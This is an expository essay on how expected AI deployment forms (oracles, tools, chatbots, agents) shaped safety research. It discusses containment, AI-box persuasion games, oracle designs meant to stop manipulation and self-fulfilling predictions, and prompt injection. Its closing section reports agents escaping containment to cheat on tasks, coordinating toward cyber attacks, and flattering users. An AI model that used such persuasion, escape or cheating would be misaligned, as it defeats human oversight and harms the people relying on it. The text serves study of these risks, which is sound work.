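# How expected forms of AI deployment have shaped safety research: oracles, tools, chatbots and agents

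## What a deployment form is and why it matters to safety research

A deployment form is the way people put an AI system to use. They might isolate it and ask it questions, for example, or give it a password and a budget. AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI from doing serious harm. Many of the systems that worried its first researchers did not exist yet, so the researchers had to imagine how intelligent a system might be and how people would use it. Expectations about deployment forms have steered a good deal of the field's work.

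A deployment form is defined by what outputs the system may produce, what its actions can affect, how many steps it takes between human checks, and who uses it.

Differences in outputs and reach are easiest to see by comparing pairs of systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions, and a medical system that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that gives treatment through connected devices. Both medical systems could use the same medical knowledge. Reach also includes how hard an action is to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, grade it on five levels, from reasoning over supplied documents to making payments and final submissions. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless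 of who approved it, so a payment is no easier to recover if a manager signed off on it.

The number of steps between checks can vary while everything else stays fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how five designs with the same model and software handle one request, for a study of generative AI's economic impact. The designs range from one where the user plans the work and occasionally asks for help to one where the user only watches. People already choose different points in that range. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's programming agent, lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

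The number of checks doesn't determine how good they are. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control" if a system asks only after it has done something irreversible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that agents now ask their own users for approval, which makes users responsible for safety checks they usually haven't been trained to do.

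Who uses the system matters because it determines who can misuse it and who will notice a mistake. The user may be a member of the public, the company that built the model or, as Feng and colleagues allow, another AI. Internal deployment, where the company itself is the user, is easy to overlook. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 agents but excludes company-internal products by design.

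### Form, capability and some basic terms

A system's deployment form is what people let it do, which may differ from what it is capable of doing. A very capable model can be required to consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended all night on simple sums. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model may pose very different risks depending on the tools and setting that its developers give it. Anthropic's figures suggest that capability and form do differ in practice. The longest stretches of work lengthened smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which the company interprets as a sign that its models could already handle more independence than users gave them. This is plausible, though growing trust, harder tasks and a changing population of users also affect the trend.

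Later sections rely on four technical terms.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, describes a language model as a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Developers can then adapt the model to hold a conversation or issue commands to other software, so a chatbot and an agent may use the same model.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving it a number called a reward, and adjusting it to collect more reward in future. If a hospital rewarded a purchasing system for each month's savings on drugs, the system might well learn to let stocks run low.

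A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, a system that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the hospital will need 100 packs of an antibiotic next quarter with probability 0.8, and 150 with probability 0.2. Each pack costs 1 and spoils if unused, and each missing pack counts as a loss of *k*. Ordering 100 packs has an expected utility of −100 − (0.2 × 50*k*), or −100 − 10*k*, while ordering 150 has an expected utility of −150. The larger order is therefore better only when *k* is above 5. If the designer sets *k* at 2, the system will correctly calculate that it should order 100 packs, which leaves the hospital with a one-in-five chance of running out.

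The antibiotic planner is a small example of misalignment. Burden defines an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or group, possibly all of humanity. The planner follows the numbers it has, but those numbers do not match what the hospital cares about. If the numbers were right and the planner forecast demand poorly, the problem would be incompetence instead. Much early safety theory treated advanced AI as a maximiser of expected utility. Burden notes that humans do not obviously behave that way, so this treatment is an assumption about future systems and needs its own justification.

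### One task in four forms

Take the hospital's whole drug budget for the next quarter, and four ways of getting an AI to plan it.

| Form | Permitted output | Reach | Human check | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers to questions | None beyond a sealed computer | Every answer, before anyone acts | A few vetted staff |
| Tool | Ranked plans with costs and shortage risks | A buyer's screen | The buyer picks a plan and places the orders | The purchasing office |
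| Chatbot | Text on almost any subject | Whoever reads it | Every reply, if the reader takes the trouble | Anyone with an account |
| Language-model agent | Orders, emails, changes to records | Supplier sites and hospital accounts | At set points, perhaps dozens of steps apart | Staff, or other AI systems |

People usually imagine the oracle as far better at the job than any pharmacist, which makes it appealing but also means nobody can check its plan by redoing the work. The machine can affect the world only through its answers. If its goals differ from the hospital's, it might recommend a plan that works only if someone connects the machine to the suppliers' network. The worry is therefore about persuasion, and about whether sealing the machine off does much good once people act on its answers.

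The tool can produce bad plans even if it has no hidden goal. The software may base its forecast on an unusually mild winter, or leave the best plan off the list because nobody specified that two drugs are interchangeable. The buyer is supposed to catch these errors, but a buyer who has accepted forty sensible plans in a row may not read the forty-first closely. Human approval is then a formality, and errors get through.

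A pharmacist might instead ask a chatbot whether one blood thinner can replace another that is out of stock. The reply is fluent but wrong, and it agrees with what the pharmacist had hinted at. The main concern here is false or flattering text, which does harm only if a reader relies on it. Staufer and colleagues use this to distinguish chatbots, which often do harm when people act on their outputs, from agents, which can do harm directly. Opening a chatbot to the public adds another problem, because the next person to ask about hospital drug supplies may be planning to steal them.

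The language-model agent gets an instruction such as "keep us stocked until March and stay within budget". It signs in to supplier sites, compares prices, orders, and updates the stock ledger. If it confuses packs with pallets at one step, the next may be a binding purchase. A supplier's web page might also contain hidden text that the agent treats as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. With agents, researchers most fear an action that takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Safin and Balta describe a close parallel in public administration, where an agent carries out every step of a procurement and writes to official records as it goes, while a human monitors but signs nothing. They consider this the hardest configuration to deploy in practice. If the hospital agent's orders stayed pending until a pharmacist released them, it would be much closer to a tool.

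As AI systems become able to do more, new safety concerns add to the earlier ones. An agent can still persuade people and write plausible nonsense. But researchers have limited time, and the form of deployment they expect helps them decide where to spend it. Those who expect oracles might study persuasion and containment, while those who expect tools might study how people read what is on a screen. For chatbots, the focus might be truthful answers, and for agents, permissions and ways to stop a process halfway.

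### From the AI box to late 2026

- 2000–2011: Researchers and hobbyists argue online about whether anyone could keep a very capable AI shut in a box. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky plays the AI in two typed role-plays, each against one human gatekeeper, and describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".
- 2012–2014: Oracles and tools get sustained attention. Armstrong and colleagues (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyse ways to control an oracle, and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a critique excerpted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, presses a tool/agent distinction that Yudkowsky disputes. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it; genies carry out single commands and sovereigns pursue open-ended aims.
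- 2015–2020: The usual subject is an agent that learns from reward, in video games, simple simulated worlds or the role of an imaginary cleaning robot.
- 2020–2024: Large language models arrive, and text becomes the main concern. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, write about chatbots under that older name, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 puts one in front of the public.
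- 2025–2026: Language models act. Staufer and colleagues find that papers on AI agents in 2025 outnumbered those of the previous five years together by more than two to one. In July 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers, carries a companion report on agents, on the ground that humans have fewer chances to intervene. By September, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* is surveying agents in digital, social, virtual and physical settings.

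These periods overlap, and the dates mark when each form received the most attention. Computer scientists were defining "agents" in the 1990s, well before the arguments about boxes. Boxing, now called containment, appears in the Singapore document as "sandboxing", a routine precaution for agents in the economy. Burden divides the same history by method, from speculation through decision theory to experiments on working systems. That division fits the record about as well, which is a reason to be careful about attributing every change in the research to changing expectations of how AI would be used.

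### Forecasts, recommendations and working assumptions

A researcher who writes about oracles may be predicting that they will be built, or recommending that people build them rather than something else. The researcher may also be using oracles as a working assumption, because oracles are what they can analyse now and the results may be useful later whatever kind of AI is built.

Authors do not always say which they mean, and some mean more than one. Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services" pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Burden observes that the model is both descriptive and prescriptive, since Drexler expects such services to come before any single general agent and also thinks them safer. Most of the objections that Burden reports are to the forecast. They are that many complex tasks do not split neatly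 into parts, and that a general agent would probably outcompete a bundle of services. Someone could accept these objections and still think the services would be safer, as Burden more or less does. The problem for the recommendation is then how to get anyone to follow it against their commercial interest.

Working assumptions are harder to refute than predictions. People who tested agents in small simulated worlds before 2020 may have done so without expecting dangerous AI to operate in one. Later events cannot prove such a researcher wrong about the future, but they can show that the results were of little use outside the simulation, which is a fair and perhaps harsher test.

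### Four disputes

The history matters for present decisions because people disagree about what happened in it and what to learn from it.

One disagreement is about which lines of work researchers dropped and later revived. The best evidence is dated research agendas (published lists of the problems a group plans to work on), counts of papers, and funding records. The main risk is mistaking a change of name for the end of a line of work. For example, a search for "boxing" would show a field dying out at a time when people were doing similar work called "containment".

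It is harder to establish whether expectations about deployment caused those shifts. The best evidence is the reasons researchers recorded at the time and the timing of the change. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, tie their priorities to when they expect capabilities to arrive and where they see demand. Expectation is a good candidate for the cause if a group changed course before the new kind of product existed, but a group that changed afterwards may have been following the available systems or funding. Burden credits the rise of deep learning with much of the turn to experiments, an explanation that does not require anyone to have forecast a deployment form.

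Transfer is the degree to which safety work for one form is useful for another. Researchers can test it directly by training a model to refuse dangerous requests in conversation, giving the same model a browser and a payment account, and seeing whether it still refuses. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, intend their work to apply to any sufficiently capable system, which would give it the widest transfer of all. It is also the hardest work to test this way, because it seldom produces a method that can be moved from one system to another.

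The remaining dispute is whether funders should hedge by paying for work that would matter only if the expected form turned out to be wrong. The answer depends partly on how accurate past forecasts have been and on the cost of maintaining a small field compared with restarting it in a hurry. Even perfect evidence on those points would not fully settle the dispute, because two funders could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much work on today's most likely problem to leave unfunded in order to support work on an unlikely one.

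## The oracle picture: a confined machine that answers questions

An oracle is appealing because it seems to separate knowing from doing. A machine that can design a vaccine need not be able to order the ingredients, so people could check the design and decide what to do with it. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the University of Oxford examined this idea at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a machine cleverer than any human could direct the future according to flawed goals. Preventing that in general had proved harder than expected, so they took up the narrower problem of how to make a machine that only answers questions safe.

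Their oracle has at least human-level intelligence and sits in a box with a single channel for questions and answers. Its operators can reset it to an earlier state, which stops it from carrying a plan from one question to the next. Its background knowledge is kept in a read-only store, so resets don't erase it. These assumptions matter because a machine that remembered its users, or kept learning from them, would have much more room to influence them.

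The authors review physical controls, which limit what the machine can reach; epistemic controls, which limit what it knows, for instance by keeping it inside a simulated world; and motivational controls, which shape what it aims at, perhaps by confining its goal to a bounded place and period. They recommend physical controls in every case but think them insufficient, and they warn against naive reliance on a simulated world. They found motivational controls promising, but using them required a better understanding of how an AI's goals work than anyone had.

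They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". They thought it might be safer because keeping a machine contained and accurate is a simpler problem than making an unrestricted one safe, and because the box makes the other controls easier to apply. They therefore recommended steering research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles, but did not predict that anyone would follow the advice.

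### The AI-box game

The idea that a clever machine could talk its way out owes much to role-plays Yudkowsky ran in 2002. People kept objecting that a gatekeeper could just keep refusing, so Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours and to pay the gatekeeper $10 for holding out. Nathan Russell let the AI out in March, and David McFadzean did so in July, with $20 at stake.

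Yudkowsky wrote down the rules after the second game. They make escape harder than in reality in some ways and easier in others. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or win through a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine. But the gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't consult friends, and the AI player dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs. Both players keep the conversation secret.

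Yudkowsky's later post *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games, played for higher stakes, of which he won one and lost two before stopping. In total he won three of five games, always as the persuader, against volunteer gatekeepers and with no transcripts. The games show that some people can be persuaded even though they can't imagine it, but they provide almost no evidence of how often a trained guard would give way, or to what.

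*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers better evidence on the general premise. In four preregistered experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting so that the human persuaders could not use an AI's words. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. A machine can evidently out-persuade skilled people through text alone, though changing someone's opinion is very different from getting a guard to break the one rule of the job.

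### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, leave open how easily a machine could manipulate people and assume the worst. In their model the confinement is perfect, but at least one possible answer would lead people to release the machine, and release earns it the highest reward available. Any sufficiently intelligent machine that maximises reward will give that answer, so Armstrong and O'Rourke change what earns reward.

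One crude fix is to switch the machine off before anyone reads its answer. Manipulation then earns nothing, but neither does accuracy. Their *counterfactual oracle* restores the reward for accuracy in five steps:

1. Someone asks for a number *F* that an automatic system can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer.
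4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule, often −(*F* − *o*)². With that rule, the expected score after an erasure is minus the variance of *F*, minus the squared gap between *o* and the average of *F*. The oracle's answer *o* can't affect the variance, so the oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting the average value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

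Suppose the hospital with the antibiotic order asks an oracle how many packs it will use next quarter, and erases one answer in a hundred. If nobody reads the forecast, the hospital will use 100 packs with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise, as before, for an average of 110. Forecasts of 100 or 110 would change nothing. A forecast of 200 would make the wards panic, hoard the drug and use exactly 200 packs.

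| Answer | Expected reward if the hospital scores answers after staff read them | Expected reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −500 | −5 |
| 110 | −400 | −4 |
| 200 | 0 | −85 |

An ordinary oracle scores best by causing the panic. The counterfactual oracle scores best by giving the honest average, because it is scored only in episodes where nobody reads its answer. However, under this scoring rule a read answer earns zero and an unread one earns zero or less, so a machine that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so. The machine must therefore have no way to influence the draw that decides whether its answer is erased.

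Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, check the design by diagramming which variables affect which. They confirm that the state of the real world, where people do read the answer, no longer affects the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning.

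Armstrong and O'Rourke's version restricts what people can ask. To find out whether a treatment works, the hospital would have to give the treatment even in the erased episodes, when nobody has seen the answer, because otherwise there would be no result to score the answer against. Staff also may not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

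### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, prevents the machine from giving a dangerous answer instead of removing the reward for giving one. Its designers write a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the machine's release. In the extreme case, the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest message capable of doing harm and permit only shorter messages.

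People read every answer and act on it, and the reward depends on what happens next. If the question is which of *n* shares will do best over the next week, the reward is (*n* − *r*) / (*n* − 1), where *r* is the chosen share's final rank. With five shares, picking the best earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. The design also works for questions with no obvious right answer. A funder choosing among research proposals could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

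It is hard to know how short an answer must be to be safe. Combining answers can also get around the limit. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can't, the oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message, which is harmless until someone combines the halves. The same problem arises with a single oracle if its reward depends on a whole series of answers, so each reward must depend on only one answer.

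### Predictions that make themselves true

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small simulation that shows the main drawback of the counterfactual design. A simple neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Whenever people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts that people read did not. When people read an otherwise perfect forecast, the actual profit ended up 30% above it. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the scoring did not reward the network for finding it.

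Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, regards this as a basic fault. Once someone has read the answer, the assumption that nobody will read it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. The objection seems right for an investor who wants to know what a company will earn, but it is less convincing for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that a prediction of a future risk *should* prove false, because people act on it. For example, a town asking about floods wants to know what will happen if it does nothing.

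Heitzig traces the problem to a debate, from the 1920s to the 1950s, about whether anyone could correctly predict social events in public. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, used a mathematical theorem to show that a public forecast can allow for its own effects and still come true. An oracle may have several such forecasts to choose from. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and the investors will see the answer. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would all come true, though 80% only precariously. The oracle has to choose among them on some basis other than accuracy, and its choice helps to decide the company's future. A machine with a hidden preference could choose the answer that served it. Everitt and colleagues give a harsher case, in which a trusted system predicts that a share will be worthless within a week, the company collapses,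 and the system receives the maximum score for accuracy.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values determined by a fixed rule, which leaves the oracle no choice over its answer. The rule starts with what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. It then adds what would happen if readers acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this step until nothing new appears. For the company that would have earned 6, a version of the rule that reports ranges gives 6 to 10.5, provided that readers' reaction to a range lies between their reactions to its two ends. But the smallest such set may leave out self-fulfilling values far from the starting point, so the founder might never hear about the 90%. Heitzig also offers a larger version that includes them but gives a vaguer answer.

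Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, focus on training, whereas older oracle research, as they describe it, tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They propose to train a predictor on fixed data and never use the consequences of its published answers as a training signal, so that nothing in training favours answers that steer the world. Where several self-fulfilling answers exist, separate code picks one by criteria that people can inspect. They prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is low only if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't happen to favour them, and they argue for these two conditions but don't prove them.

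### The problems that came first

Besides containment and persuasion, researchers who imagined an oracle had to deal with self-fulfilling predictions and work out which questions were safe to ask. A tool AI, like an oracle, leaves people to take the actions, but its advocates usually imagine ordinary software rather than a superintelligence in a box, so containment matters less to them.

Other safety problems seemed remote for an oracle, which has no body and runs no trials. One is side effects that nobody thought to forbid, as when a household robot knocks over a vase on its way to the sink. Another is safe exploration, since a system that learns by trial and error may have to do something dangerous to discover that it is dangerous. Everitt and colleagues consider it an advantage that question-answering systems neither affect the world directly nor plan far ahead.

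An oracle's plan can still cause side effects when someone carries it out. Suppose a hospital asks for the cheapest way to store its vaccines without mentioning that a laboratory keeps samples in the same freezer. The staff could ruin those samples by following the oracle's plan. Within the oracle picture, this looks like a badly framed question, so preventing it is the responsibility of whoever asks.

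### Others can still build agents

Even if one of these designs works perfectly and keeps the oracle's owner safe from it, other organisations can still build agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the pressures to do so, including military rivalry and the economic value of human-level AI, estimated at about 10 quadrillion dollars. An oracle can also become an agent if its owner repeatedly asks what to do next to reach some goal, does it and reports the result. A short program could run that loop without a human.

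This objection to relying on oracles alone seems decisive to me, and the usual reply accepts it but treats an oracle as a means of solving the remaining problems. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues list three uses for a question-answering system with no goals of its own. It could speed up science, check the actions that other people's agents propose and block the risky ones, and help researchers build more capable AI safely. They also hope that countries would find it easier to agree on limits for agents if they could get many of the same benefits from systems that aren't agents.

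The reply has weak points. A system that checks agents protects people only from agents whose developers install it. Help with research takes time, and a competitor may not wait. The safest oracle designs are also poorly suited to safety research, because a question like "How do we build a safe agent?" has no numerical answer that an automatic system could measure and no short list of answers to choose from. Mathematical proofs fit these designs much better because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a program can check a proof, and the result doesn't depend on who reads the proof. The value of the reply therefore depends on how many safety problems researchers can state as theorems, or on whether a predictor like Bengio's can be trustworthy without such tight limits.

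### The oracle as a theorist's assumption

Theorists also use oracles without intending to build one. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether an AI can help people with good intentions without helping those with bad ones. In their model, an oracle gives public advice to a defender and an attacker, each of whom gains only what the other loses. The oracle has no limits on what it can compute, but it doesn't know who is reading its advice.

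They prove that if the oracle always tells the defender enough to find the best defence, it can never keep the best attack from the attacker. An attacker who knows the best defence can work out the best attack by solving a set of linear equations. The same paper gives a simpler example about missing information, in which treasure lies in one of two places and two players each search one. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise they get half each. With no advice, each player averages 1/2. Telling only the defender where the treasure is raises the defender's average to 3/4, and telling both returns it to 1/2.

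The formal model includes no box or escape, and its oracle has no hidden goal. This makes the result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even when the machine is on the defender's side. Mattsson and colleagues doubt that anyone could build such an oracle and keep it the only one, because building one would show others that it was possible. They also note that real systems would be far more limited than the one in their proofs. They discuss vetting users as a possible solution, which some companies already do when they give their newest models to approved customers first.

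## The tool picture: a system that advises and does not act

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the research charity where Yudkowsky worked. The institute thought that someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 to 100 years. Karnofsky uses the term for a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The institute believed that such a machine would maximise a utility function and that nobody would be able to stop it, so researchers had to work out beforehand which utility functions would be good for people. It called this project "Friendliness theory".

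Karnofsky doubted that anyone could do this. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results. He thought it would be safer to build something like Google Maps, which people can test and whose advice they can ignore.

### Calculate, then display

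Google Maps scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or throw the route away. The software gains nothing if the driver accepts, so there is no reason to expect tricks. Karnofsky generalised from this to two sets of instructions:

- **Tool:** (1) Calculate which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. (2) Summarise the calculation for the user, including *A*, its likely effects and other actions that score well.
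- **Agent:** (1) Calculate which action *A* would maximise *P*, given *D*. (2) Execute *A*.

Only the second step differs. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and so can leave out the instruction to execute. The tool is instructed to work out what would maximise *P* and report the answer, not to maximise *P* itself. This also separates the tool from the oracle of the box debates, which Karnofsky described as an agent that people hope to control by trapping it. A tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but it would have no motive to deceive.

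Karnofsky concluded that tools "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software could run as a tool and kept getting better. He also concluded that a tool-AGI could help people design a safe agent and test any proposed utility function before giving it to one. That help might make all earlier work on Friendliness theory moot, in which case donors in 2012 were paying for work that a tool-AGI could later do for less money.

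Karnofsky also answered three objections. Some people expected AGI to emerge from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky replied that self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool. Others worried that a tool would have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data, *D*, as fixed, and can display a proposal for collecting more if that would help. The third objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky thought that anyone that reckless would also skip the Friendliness theory, so the remedy was security against such people.

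### Yudkowsky's reply

Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to the point about tools. Yudkowsky wrote one within months, making three main arguments.

Yudkowsky's first argument was that the tool, which he called a planning oracle, would look much like an agent on the inside. Both need a model of the world that predicts the effects of actions, some representation of what the user wants, and a method of searching for good plans. Someone has to check that the mathematics of each part does what its designers think it does. Building the tool would therefore require almost the same people as building the agent.

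The search is harder than the Google Maps example suggests. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, yet mathematicians needed decades to find a program that could solve every position in at most 20 moves. On harder problems, a planner will return a fairly good plan that its search happens to find rather than the best one, so its output depends on the search method as well as on *P*.

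Yudkowsky's second argument was that somebody has to specify what "summarise for the user" means. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reasons were a tree of billions of positions, so somebody has to decide how software chooses what to show. If the hospital's drug planner picks whichever summary leaves the buyer with the most accurate beliefs, it may favour a gloomy forecast that comes true because the buyer acts on it. If it picks the summary that leads to the best result for the hospital, it will prefer a false summary that gets a good plan approved to a true one that doesn't. Nobody had a specification of "just make suggestions" that avoided both problems.

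The third argument was that tools were not an obvious answer that the institute had carelessly missed. Yudkowsky listed eminent AI researchers who had never proposed them, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Most software also acts without waiting for approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a car adjusts its fuel mix. People notice the programs that show them options because those are the ones they use directly.

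The last argument successfully defends the institute against the charge of negligence, but it has little bearing on whether tools are safer. The first is convincing about skills but less so about risk, because two machines can share most of their parts and still differ in how much damage they do before someone steps in, which was Karnofsky's main concern.

For the display step, the answer depends on whether programmers fix the format of the summary in advance or train the software on how readers react. Google Maps uses a fixed format. It draws the whole route, so a driver can see if it crosses a lake. Karnofsky's claim holds in such cases, though a fixed-format summary of a complicated plan may be useless. Training on readers' reactions selects for displays that produce certain reactions. Developers now train chatbots this way, and Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*,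 blames this training for their flattery, since text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. Yudkowsky's worry has therefore come true in a mild form in systems that only talk.

The tool picture made containment and the design of utility functions look less urgent. It made it more important that people can understand a plan and will keep checking, but few people in the 2012 exchange treated these as research problems in their own right.

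### Why competition favours agents

Karnofsky had treated choosing an agent as reckless. In 2016 the essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that ordinary users would choose agents too, because they want results rather than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions would generally prefer to be driven there.

Human approval also takes time, and its share of the total grows as the software improves. Suppose the hospital's software takes 50 minutes to plan an order and the buyer takes 10 minutes to review it. If the software becomes instantaneous, the job takes 10 minutes instead of 60, and no further improvement in the software can shorten it. A hospital may not mind, but Gwern calls a delay like this crippling for a trading firm whose rivals have no reviewer.

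The person reviewing the system's advice may also stop adding anything to it. Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level did well by choosing among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the humans on the other team had made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is unusually easy to discover that the human has become a liability, whereas in a hospital it may take years to find out.

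Gwern's other main argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should at least match the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. In practice it should do better, because a system that chooses what to learn from learns faster. For example, if a drug works above some unknown dose and there are 1,024 doses to try, a learner that chooses each test can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it needs 10 tests. A learner that gets results for randomly chosen doses needs about a thousand to be equally precise. Similarly, the Go program AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

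This argument supports a weaker claim than Gwern's title. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine, and none of them requires real-world powers such as access to a bank account. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside computers, and someone could have used the finished program only to suggest moves. The evidence supports letting a system act during training, but developers could still deploy the trained system as a tool. Only the economic argument bears on deployment, and it is the stronger of the two.

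Gwern also doubted the original example, Google Maps. It may be a tool for each driver, but thousands of drivers follow its advice and change the traffic it predicts. Having a human approve each route does little to control the combined effect.

### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the source of the bounded-services model, accepts much of Gwern's account of the technology but disputes its conclusion. At the hospital, one service might forecast drug needs, another compare suppliers and a third place orders. AI research also consists of tasks, so services could automate it and speed up progress without any single system improving itself or holding a long-term goal.

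Unlike Karnofsky's tool, some of these services would act. The ordering service, for example, spends money. The proposal therefore answers the objection that people want things done, but it is more vulnerable to the objection that tasks don't divide neatly. If the supplier service has information about a factory strike that the forecaster lacks, the hospital loses money, whereas a single agent handling the whole job might avoid the loss. Drexler nevertheless expected specialised systems to win commercially.

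### How the forecasts turned out

A few months after ChatGPT's release, one commenter in the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because people were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. The discussion has only a handful of comments and no systematic evidence, but the commenter's judgment about Gwern has held up well.

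Karnofsky was right that people would for a while consult the most capable AI and then follow or ignore its advice. But chatbots work quite differently from the tool he described. A chatbot has no list of scored options and no separate step that displays the calculation. It generates a reply, and if someone asks for its reasons, it generates those too. Chatbots therefore lack the transparency that was supposed to make tools safe.

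The claim that tools would make Friendliness theory moot held up better than one might expect. Another commenter recalled a 2017 talk about how hard it would be to write a goal by hand that would get a machine to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. By 2023 language models generally understood what a person meant by such a request, because they had learned from human text. Training had avoided much of the specification problem without help from a tool-AGI, though nobody had solved the problem as the theorists posed it. The same commenter thought that worries about deception and power-seeking remained, and a model that understands a request can still be dishonest about how it carries it out.

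The spread of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 settles more of the argument. Leading companies now train their models to use software and complete tasks, as Gwern expected. Gwern's claim about learning also looks more plausible than it did in 2023. Bengio describes three kinds of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that developers now use, one of which teaches models to reason before answering questions with checkable answers. So even a system that only answers questions may now owe much of its ability to reinforcement learning.

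Karnofsky's answer to the race for power has held up badly. The companies that build agents use a good deal of safety training, which Karnofsky had expected reckless builders to ignore, and some of their agents still misbehave. Bengio's September 2026 essay is about agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody gave them, including cyber attacks.

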